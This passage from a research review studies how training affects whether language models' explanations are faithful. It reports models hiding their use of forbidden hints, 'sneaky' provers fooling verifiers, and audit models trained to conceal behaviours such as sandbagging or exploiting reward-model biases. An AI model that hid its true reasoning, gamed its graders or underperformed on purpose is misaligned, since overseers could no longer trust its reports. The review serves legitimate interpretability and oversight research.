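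This count includes some accidental switches, because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Before training, 13.7% of BiasQA answers switched to the stereotype without an admission when the profession was present, but reliance was only 4.8 points. At least 8.9% of answers must therefore have switched the other way, and the profession's stereotype can't easily explain those. After training with the larger reward model, reliance was 17.6 points, so fewer of the switches look accidental. The increase in unfaithful explanations that really involve the stereotype is therefore probably larger than the rise from 13.7% to 20.8%.

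### Telling the reward model what the model did

To address this, Ferreira and colleagues give the reward model some of the information it lacks. They apply the counterfactual test to each response by running the model on the prompt with and without the hint. If the answers differ suspiciously, they add a sentence to the response before the reward model scores it. For Math Book, the sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model can then penalise hidden use of the hint in the same way as open use.

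They tried two rules for adding this warning. The broad rule adds it whenever the answers with and without the hint differ. The narrow rule adds it only if the answer with the hint is correct (or stereotypical, for BiasQA) and the answer without the hint isn't. The narrow rule flags fewer changes that happened by chance, but for maths it needs the answer key.

When the larger reward model was used to select the best of 16 responses, the narrow rule removed 41% of the reliance on the maths solutions and 71% of the reliance on professions. The broad rule removed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the warning to every response did little, so the benefit comes from the information in the warning, not just its wording.

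The next table gives the share of unfaithful explanations after preference optimisation. "Single" results use one response made of the most probable words, and "majority" results use the majority answer from 16 varied responses.

| Reward model used in training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
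| Smaller | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Smaller, broad rule | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Smaller, narrow rule | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Larger | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Larger, broad rule | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Larger, narrow rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The warnings brought every BiasQA figure below its level before training. They helped much less with Math Book, where every trained model in the majority column still gave more unfaithful explanations than the untrained one.

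The warnings also reduced use of the hint more than they increased honesty about it. When the narrow rule guided the choice among 16 responses, stereotypical answers fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, but admissions stayed at about 30%. This is because Ferreira and colleagues add the warning whether or not the response already contains an admission, so a model that admits using the hint gains nothing over one that hides it. The explanations become more faithful mainly because the model uses the hint less often. That is useful when the model shouldn't use the hint, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants the model to describe acceptable reasons accurately.

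The method takes a modest amount of computing, since it needs a second set of responses, to the prompts without the hint, but no further training of the reward model. The harder part is knowing in advance which feature to suspect, how to remove it without changing the rest of the question, and what the warning should say. For example, nobody would have thought to prepare a version of Siegel and colleagues' street scene without the word "greyish". Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one language model look for features from a list and another rewrite the prompt, but somebody would still have to write the list.

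The researchers also tested whether the training carries over to a new subject by giving 300 programming questions in the same format to the models trained on Math Book. The narrow rule reduced reliance on the solutions in three of four comparisons, by about two points at most, and admissions hardly changed.

### Evidence from other models

An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), found a similar preference in a different judge, GPT-4o. Chua and Evans added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They collected pairs of responses in which the same model gave the same answer, but only one response mentioned the cue's influence. GPT-4o then rated each response from 0 to 10 on how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response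 that didn't mention the cue's influence in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote them.

The instruction not to be biased, which came with some of the cues, doesn't fully explain the lower scores for admissions, because GPT-4o also preferred responses without admissions when the cues had no such instruction. Chua and Evans suggest that a judge who doesn't know the cue changed the answer may think an admission is made up. People may also prefer a simple argument to one that wavers. The shorter response hid the cue in 69% to 82% of cases, so a reward that penalises length could also favour hiding it. However, GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that AI companies had used, which the researchers didn't have.

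Chua and Evans also compared models with different training. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue changed its answer. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same pretrained model, did so in 7%. Rewarding only the answer doesn't penalize a model for admitting that a cue influenced it. Chua and Evans suggest it may even encourage such admissions indirectly, if writing down every relevant consideration helps the model answer correctly.

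This comparison can't show that reward models caused the difference, because the two DeepSeek models differ in other ways, including how much they write. A Llama model that had only been fine-tuned on R1's responses described the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. Imitating a style of reasoning can evidently raise admissions a lot without any change in reward. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model admitted that the question had influenced it, however the model was trained. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models with six kinds of hint and also found that admissions vary with the model's architecture, training and the kind of hint.

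Other researchers have found more faithful explanations in models trained on human feedback. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained Llama 3 models with the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions, using questions from US medical licensing exams. They changed or removed concepts in each question, such as a symptom, and measured how much the answers changed. They scored faithfulness as the correlation between the changes in answers and each concept's importance according to the explanations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

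| Model | Pretrained only | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.084 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.019 | 0.286 |

McMillan and colleagues had expected the opposite. But they used only 20 questions, and the uncertainty is large. For the 8B model, the 90% intervals run from −0.27 to 0.31 before instruction training and from −0.01 to 0.59 after it. All four intervals in the comparison include zero. The pretrained models also wrote longer and more confusing explanations, which made the scoring noisier, and their answers changed more easily when the question changed. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores may partly reflect better instruction-following rather than more faithful explanations.

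The much larger study by Siegel and colleagues compared 34 pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. Instruction training made it possible to control the length of explanations through the prompt, but it didn't clearly make the models better or worse at mentioning the words that changed their answers while leaving out the words that didn't.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that conclusions about what affects faithfulness may contradict each other because researchers use different tests and models. For example, testing whether a model admits to using a forbidden hint measures a different skill from testing whether it gives the right weight to each symptom in a medical question.

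The studies also start with models at different stages of training. McMillan and colleagues use models that can barely explain themselves on request, and measure the effect of instruction training as a whole, not just the human feedback. Ferreira and colleagues add more preference optimisation to a model that has already had this training. Both results could be right if early training teaches a model to give coherent reasons and later training teaches it which reasons to leave out.

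But the most convincing explanation is that preference optimisation does harm when the judge would penalise a model for giving its true reason. A Math Book explanation loses points for mentioning the solution, whereas a medical explanation can mention the symptom that decided the answer without losing any. This conflict is rare in the common-sense questions used by Siegel and colleagues. They recommended studying tasks in which a model can reach its best accuracy only by using something it is supposed to ignore, which closely describes Math Book.

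*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a similar rule for rewards on a model's written reasoning, based on whether the reward conflicts with what the model needs to write to do the task, supports it, or has no bearing on it. In one experiment, the model had to track the state of a coin through a series of flips, and a length penalty conflicted with writing down each step. Although it was never rewarded for hiding anything, the model switched to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret reliably.

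Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with 200 maths problems supports this explanation, since the reward model penalised admissions only when the prompt forbade using the solutions. But the experiment measured scores, not the effects of training. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same problems, with and without the instruction not to use the solutions, and compare how often each version admits to using them.

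## Rewarding explanations for the answers and decisions they lead to

A developer who doesn't trust people's opinions of an explanation can look at what they do after reading it. Suppose people have to label the race-dog pair themselves. If 50% choose "contradiction" without an explanation and 80% choose it after reading one, the explanation helped, whether or not they liked it. In its simplest form, the score is

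score = probability that a reader of the explanation gives the correct answer

Computing this reward requires only a correct answer, which is useful when nobody knows the correct explanation. For example, a person almost certainly wrote any Reddit post that predates ChatGPT, even if nobody can say what makes it sound human.

The reader can be a person or a model, including the model that wrote the explanation.

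### Models as readers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own rationales, keeping only those that led to the right answer. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and then an answer for each CommonsenseQA training question. They fine-tuned the original model on the rationales they kept, then repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer, asked for a rationale that led there, and trained on that rationale as if the model had written it without being told the answer. Accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly.

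Filtering rationales by their answers lets some bad reasoning through. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model has to say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." The answer is right, so the filter would keep this rationale.

The problem is worse when questions have fewer answer options. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the other half are worthless and leave the model guessing. Out of every hundred rationales, with five options, the filter keeps 50 sound ones and 10 worthless ones, so one in six of those kept is worthless. With two options, it keeps 25 worthless ones, or one in three. Zelikman and colleagues warn about two-option questions and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning.

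An explanation can also lead a reader to the right answer by giving it away. To prevent this, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, took the explanations away before the test. A student model learned to predict the outputs of a teacher model, either with or without the teacher's explanations, which were highlighted words. It then had to predict the teacher's outputs on new texts without any explanations. The explanations' score was the difference they made to the student's accuracy:

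score = accuracy after training with explanations − accuracy after training without them

The "correct" answer here is whatever the teacher outputs, even if the teacher is wrong.

To check that explanations couldn't score well by giving away the answer, Pruthi and colleagues made some useless ones for film reviews. These highlighted the first tenth of the words if the teacher's label was positive and the next tenth if it was negative, so a student who saw them during the test could have got every label right without reading the review. A student trained on these explanations but tested without them had an accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for a student that had never had explanations and 93.9% for one trained on highlights taken from the teacher's attention. The researchers also tried 30 people as students. The people given random highlights did best, but the differences between kinds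 of highlight were not statistically significant. The study used the score only to evaluate explanations, not to train a model to write them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way, using a weaker model as the reader. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

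The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The main model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest ones from both roles. By the end, the main model solved more problems than it had before any of this training, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as its original ones. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

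Retraining the verifier on the sneaky solutions made it harder to fool. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a model only for high ratings from a verifier built with about a thousandth as much computing power. When the verifier came from an early round, the model learned to earn high ratings with solutions that were mostly wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues aim only for solutions that people can check, not for accurate accounts of how the model found the answer.

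### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Developers could train on preferences alone if people preferred the explanations that helped them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave them recommendations with two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

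Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists to the similar plates, and 65% trusted them more. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% with the ingredient lists. A developer who followed their preferences would have chosen the explanations that left people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

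The preference also depended on the task. When people in another experiment had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, 62% preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting the AI's answer have to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can accept its recommendation without doing so.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the explanations the same and changed how people received them. The 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to click, decide first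 or wait, and 49% for people with no AI. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

The demanding designs helped most but got slightly lower average ratings than the immediate ones, at 3.62 against 3.78 out of 5 for preference and 3.72 against 3.91 for trust. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the demanding designs more complex. The researchers describe a trade-off in which the most helpful designs got the least favourable ratings, but their data support only the weaker claim that ratings were a poor guide to which designs helped.

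### Training on people's decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. In their main task, people read a short social media post and decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. Their method, HD-RL, collects people's decisions, trains a simulator to predict them, and uses the simulator's predictions as the reward.

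The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one of the same length from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real Reddit user. They used 60% of the resulting pairs to collect decisions, 25% to train the explaining model and 15% for the final experiment.

For each post in the first group, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote an explanation, and the researchers kept the two that differed most. Every explanation was a list of two to six points beginning with "Look for", such as "Look for colloquial expressions". The researchers left out the verdict because they worried that people would simply adopt it.

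Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, an average of 3.9 for each combination of post and explanation. After every decision, the website showed them the correct answer. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human-written posts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones, because they chose "human" about 60% of the time for both kinds of post.

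The researchers had fewer than four decisions per combination, so they thought that fine-tuning a whole language model as the simulator would risk overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Instead, they ran each post and explanation through an unmodified copy of Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and took 5,120 activations from its last layer. They trained five small networks to predict from these activations how likely people were to choose "AI", and the simulator averaged the five predictions.

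On posts it hadn't trained on, the simulator had a loss of 0.57. A version that received only the post had a loss of 0.67, roughly what it would get by always predicting a 40% chance of "AI". Evidently, the post alone was of very little help in predicting what people would choose, and adding the explanations helped a lot.

Training depends on telling better explanations of the same post from worse ones. Given two explanations, the simulator picked the one that had led to more correct decisions 64.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 72.4% when the explanations' shares of correct decisions differed by at least 25 percentage points. Because there were so few decisions per explanation, the observed differences are noisy, and the simulator may be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

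### The logarithmic reward

The reward for an explanation is

reward = log(predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

Suppose an AI wrote the post, and the simulator predicts that 40% of people will choose "AI" after reading explanation A and 70% after reading explanation B. A's reward is log 0.4, or −0.92, and B's is log 0.7, or −0.36, so B gets the higher reward. If a person had written the post, the probability of a correct decision would be 60% with A and 30% with B, and A would get the higher reward, −0.51 compared with −1.20.

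The model that writes the explanations is prompted with only the post, and this label affects it only through the reward. To earn high rewards, the model therefore has to infer who probably wrote the post and list features that lead readers to the same conclusion.

The logarithm gives more weight to improvements when the probability is low. Raising the probability of a correct decision from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. As a result, training can favour a model that leads to fewer correct decisions. For example, one model's explanations might always give readers a 60% chance of being right, while another's give them a 90% chance half the time and a 35% chance otherwise. The second model leads to more correct decisions (62.5%), but its average reward is lower (−0.58 versus −0.51). Shu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest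 trying the probability itself as the reward.

For each post, the model wrote eight explanations, which the researchers compared using GRPO. They included the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each token. A hundred extra tokens would lower the reward by 0.1, about as much as a fall in the predicted probability from 50% to 45%.

### What readers decided

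In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. One group saw only the posts, and the other six also saw explanations written by different versions of Qwen 3.6. Two of these versions had no further training. One was given a simple request for an explanation, and the other was also given examples of explanations that had helped or misled people.

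The other four versions were trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. One was HD-RL, one was trained on people's preferences, and one was rewarded according to whether its own verdict was correct. The fourth used the HD-RL method, but with 21,263 decisions made by Qwen instead of people. The table gives accuracy statistically adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

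| Explanations from | People | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Untrained model, simple request | 60 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Untrained model, with examples | 38 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Model trained on preferences | 97 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Model trained on its own verdicts | 326 | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
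| Model trained on Qwen's decisions | 350 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| HD-RL | 325 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The 95% interval for HD-RL runs from 62.2% to 65.3%, well above the 53.5% to 56.8% for the next best group. Most of its advantage comes from AI-written posts. All the other explanations helped people recognise human-written posts, but people who saw them still scored below 50% on AI-written ones.

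The groups were random, but the researchers didn't run them all at the same time, so some of the differences could reflect who visited the website when. The smaller groups' results are also much less certain, though this is unlikely to explain HD-RL's lead over two groups of similar size.

The model trained on its own verdicts identified the author correctly 85.6% of the time, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time. Again, rewarding only the answer did little to improve the explanations.

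Qwen was also a poor substitute for human readers. When it acted as a participant in the original data collection, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI-written text. If so, explanations that would help or mislead a person might not do the same to Qwen. Training on Qwen's decisions raised readers' accuracy by about 5 points over no explanation, while training on people's decisions raised it by almost 14.

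The model trained on preferences learned to write explanations that people liked but that did little to improve their decisions. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations from 1,819 people and trained a reward model on them. In a separate check with 85 people, participants preferred the resulting explanations to ones from the original three models 62.2% of the time. But readers of these explanations recognised only 44.9% of AI-written posts, no better than people with no explanation, who recognised 45.4%. This may be because, when two explanations of an AI-written post disagreed about whether its author was an AI or a human, people chose the correct one only 50.8% of the time. The reward model could therefore learn almost nothing from these choices about which explanation would lead readers to the truth. It could learn a bias towards length, since people chose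 the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it was more than 50 words longer.

The researchers also tested HD-RL on another task, in which people read a speech from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions by 2,413 people, then ran the final experiment with another 480 people and 300 new speeches. These participants were right 50.7% of the time with no explanation, 51.2% with explanations from an untrained model that had received examples, and 61.7% with explanations from HD-RL. The gain is similar to the one on Reddit posts, but this experiment didn't test explanations trained on preferences or on the model's own verdicts.

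### Cues that convey a verdict

HD-RL's explanations don't include a verdict, but readers can often infer one. In one AI-written post, a student asks for help building a computer processor and adds, "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The HD-RL explanation cites this as an example of "carefully balanced disclaimers", which suggests that AI wrote the post. The model trained on preferences cites nearly the same words as a sign of "self-aware ethical boundaries common in genuine student queries", which suggests that a person wrote it.

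Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify explanations by whether their cues suggested a human or an AI author. Words such as "polished" and "balanced" counted as AI cues, and words such as "awkward" and "slang" as human cues. The cues suggested an AI author in 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations for AI-written posts, compared with less than 40% for every other model.

This difference may account for nearly all of HD-RL's advantage on AI-written posts. Before any training, people were right about these posts 65.3% of the time when the cues suggested an AI and 37.3% of the time when they suggested a human. If readers of HD-RL's explanations responded to the cues in the same way, their accuracy should be

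0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%

They actually scored 60.8%. With only 40% of explanations suggesting an AI, the same calculation gives 48.5%, and the best of the other groups scored 48.3%. The close match may be partly luck, since the percentages come from different people and explanations and depend on GPT-5.4's classifications. But it suggests that HD-RL helped mainly by making the cues suggest the right author more often, rather than by making each cue more informative.

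If so, a one-word verdict might have worked as well or better, but no group in the experiment saw one. Anyone who adopted the verdicts of the model trained on its own verdicts would have been right 85.6% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than HD-RL's readers. A real group would probably have scored lower, because people don't always follow recommendations, but nobody knows by how much.

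The 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows why it matters to include a group that sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation. People judging meals were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the recommendation alone and 74% with both a recommendation and an explanation. Without the recommendation-only group, all 28 points of improvement might have been credited to the explanation, although 22 of them came from the recommendation.

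An explanation can still be more useful than a verdict if it helps people notice when the model is wrong, but readers here seem to have followed the cues more than they checked them. When the cues wrongly suggested a human author, accuracy on AI-written posts was 37.3%, lower than the 45.4% for people in the later experiment who saw only the post. Those posts may have been harder, though. A better test would show some people only a verdict and others an explanation suggesting the same answer, then compare how often each group rejects that answer when it is wrong.

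Explanations might also teach people to recognise AI-written text for themselves. Pruthi and colleagues' method would test this by letting people practise with explanations and then judge new posts without them. In the HD-RL experiment, people always saw the explanation. Across all groups, their accuracy did not improve significantly as they judged more posts.

### Why useful explanations can be unfaithful

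The HD-RL reward depends on the post, the explanation and the correct label, but not on how the explaining model recognised the author. Shu and colleagues don't measure faithfulness, and they note that even explanations that aren't fully faithful affect people's decisions.

To take an invented example, suppose the model recognises AI-written posts because they use "honestly" too often. Many readers take casual language as a sign of a human author, so an explanation giving the model's real reason could lead them to the wrong answer and earn a low reward. The explanation "Look for carefully balanced disclaimers" would earn a higher reward, even if disclaimers didn't influence the model's judgment. The true reason scores worse here because readers misunderstand it, whereas with the forbidden maths solutions it scored worse because it revealed a broken instruction.

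The cues don't have to be true in general either. An explanation with a made-up rule about how AI systems write earns a high reward whenever people believe the rule and it happens to lead them to the correct label. The labels prevent training from rewarding an explanation that misleads people about who wrote the post, but they don't show whether its other claims are true. If someone reversed the labels, the same procedure would train a model to lead people to wrong decisions.

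If a person only wants to know whether an AI wrote a post, it may not matter whether the cues in the explanation are the ones the model used, as long as they lead to the right answer. But someone deciding whether to trust the model on a new kind of text needs to know what it relies on, and the reward doesn't favor explanations that reveal this.

### Explanations the simulator hasn't seen

The simulator learned from explanations by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, but it then had to score explanations by Qwen, which was being trained to raise the simulator's predictions. Shu and colleagues compared those predictions with people's decisions in the final experiment. These percentages are unadjusted, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

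| Explanations from | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Model trained on its own verdicts | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Model trained on Qwen's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| HD-RL | 71.2% | 63.7% |

The researchers conclude that the simulator tracks people closely, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points when they treat human-written and AI-written posts separately. It also correctly predicted that HD-RL would do best. But the only explanations whose overall effect it overestimated were HD-RL's, the ones trained to score well with it. It predicted that HD-RL would beat the model trained on Qwen's decisions by 16 points, and the real difference was less than 9.

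This is consistent with over-optimisation. Some of the improvement in reward came from explanations that persuaded the simulator more than they persuaded people. HD-RL still helped readers a lot, so the problem was limited in this experiment, but longer training could make it worse. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows over-optimisation but doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes.

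Kirchner and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by training a new verifier in every round on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones. HD-RL could do something similar by collecting decisions on the newly trained explanations, updating the simulator and training again. Kirchner's team could automate this because a program can check a maths answer against the answer key. For HD-RL, every round would need new decisions from people, and the first set took four months to collect.

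## Ground truth taken from the model itself

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody can write faithful explanations for a model to imitate, because nobody knows why the model did what it did. That changes if researchers give the model a reason themselves, or run experiments to measure what influenced its answer. They then have grounds to believe certain statements about that particular model, and can use these instead of human rationales as fine-tuning targets.

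### Planting preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each choose between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo. Five attributes describe each option, and the researchers gave every character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character picks the option with the higher total:

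total = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value of the attribute)

As an invented example, suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, each attribute has a value from 0 to 1, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores −54 + 16 = −38, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.4 scores −18 + 8 = −10. Macbeth picks the second condo, although it is smaller, because he dislikes high ceilings.

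Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and calculated the weights that best accounted for those choices. The calculated weights correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights calculated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

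Random weights matter because a model could otherwise guess them. Most buyers like high ceilings, so a model with ordinary preferences could describe its own correctly just by describing what people in general prefer. Macbeth is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, so common sense doesn't help. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the models without planted preferences, and the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their choices, because they had made those choices in other sessions.

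Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also made reports more accurate for preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This may be the most useful result, since developers mostly want to know about preferences they didn't plant. But guessing is also hardest to rule out here, because common sense could produce both the choices and the reports. Some of the gain might come from learning how to use the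 scale, for example that a preference for low prices calls for a negative number.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted behaviours instead of preferences. They fine-tuned 682 copies of a model (Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters in most experiments), each to behave in a particular way. One copy added mistakes when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and another kept bringing up tidal pools. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour.

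Each training example combines a copy, a general question about unusual behaviour and a correct answer in the first person. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that only the adapter changes. The same adapter has to produce a different description in each copy, even when the question is the same, so it can't memorise one answer and has to draw on what differs between the copies. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a copy's parameters as the original's plus a difference, and says the adapter makes the copy answer questions about that difference.

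After this stage, Shenoy and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to discourage the adapter from making up behaviours. The adapter produced reports for copies it hadn't trained on, and a language model scored their accuracy from 1 to 10. This judge was given the behaviours the researchers had planted, so a false report couldn't be chosen just because it sounded convincing. In each pair, the chosen report scored at least 7 and the rejected one at least two points lower.

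They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and have been trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator made ten guesses at a model's behaviour, and at least one was correct 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. When questioned directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once. Both the behaviours and the way the models had learned them were unlike those in the adapter's training.

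The adapter was better at revealing what a model does than why it does it. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of reward models. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without, but it never reported their shared aim of scoring well with reward models. Nine other models answered harmful requests if both the request and the answer were encrypted. For seven of these, a program that summarised the adapter's reports inferred at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the encryption.

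The adapter's false reports are a bigger problem. On models without any of the planted behaviours, it tends to produce reports of behaviours from its training data. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform. The adapter produced claims of some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't sandbag. At these rates, if one model in ten sandbagged, fewer than one in five claims of sandbagging would be true.

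Larger models gained more from an adapter. For new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised the larger model's rate from 20.5% to 64.4%, but its rate on AuditBench levelled off at around 10%. The adapter was also worse at describing behaviours that a model had before the adapter's training began. It described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added them after that training.

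Adding even a single list of numbers to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information in an accessible form and that the adapter mostly elicits it. The adapter's success may depend on how the model learned the behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that an adapter of this kind failed on models fine-tuned with four times as many added parameters per layer and no changes to their last layers.

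### Measuring what is already there

Planting covers only the facts that researchers think to plant. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead measured facts about existing models and trained other models to state them. To have a model explain itself, they trained a copy to describe the unchanged original. They asked three kinds of question.

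Li and colleagues trained the explaining model to describe, among other things, what a feature represents. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that tends to appear with a particular kind of input. If it is strong for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Automated tools had already labelled many thousands of features this way. Li and colleagues inserted a feature into the explaining model's input as if it were a word, and trained the model to produce the feature's label.

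Another question was which activations affect the target model's answer. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model answers "France". Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers replaced its activations at one word, across a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed to "Italy". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

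They also measured the effect of a cue by adding a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then removing it to see whether the answer changed. Again, the explaining model had to predict the result.

The table compares a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained on the same labels. For features, the score is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how closely the description matches the label. The other scores are the percentages of predictions that are exactly correct.

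| Question | Model being explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature represents | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing activations | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference in every case. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had worded the hint so that this happened in about half. Training on measurements of their own behaviour might therefore help the models that failed to mention forbidden maths solutions. But Li and colleagues asked directly about the hint, and a model that can answer such a question won't necessarily mention the hint unprompted.

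Li and colleagues see the advantage of self-explanation as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings better than other models can. More capable models didn't have the same advantage. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored at most 74.1 on the smaller Llama's features. When tested on whole sets of activations instead of single features, the larger model scored 33.8 and the smaller one 49.7.

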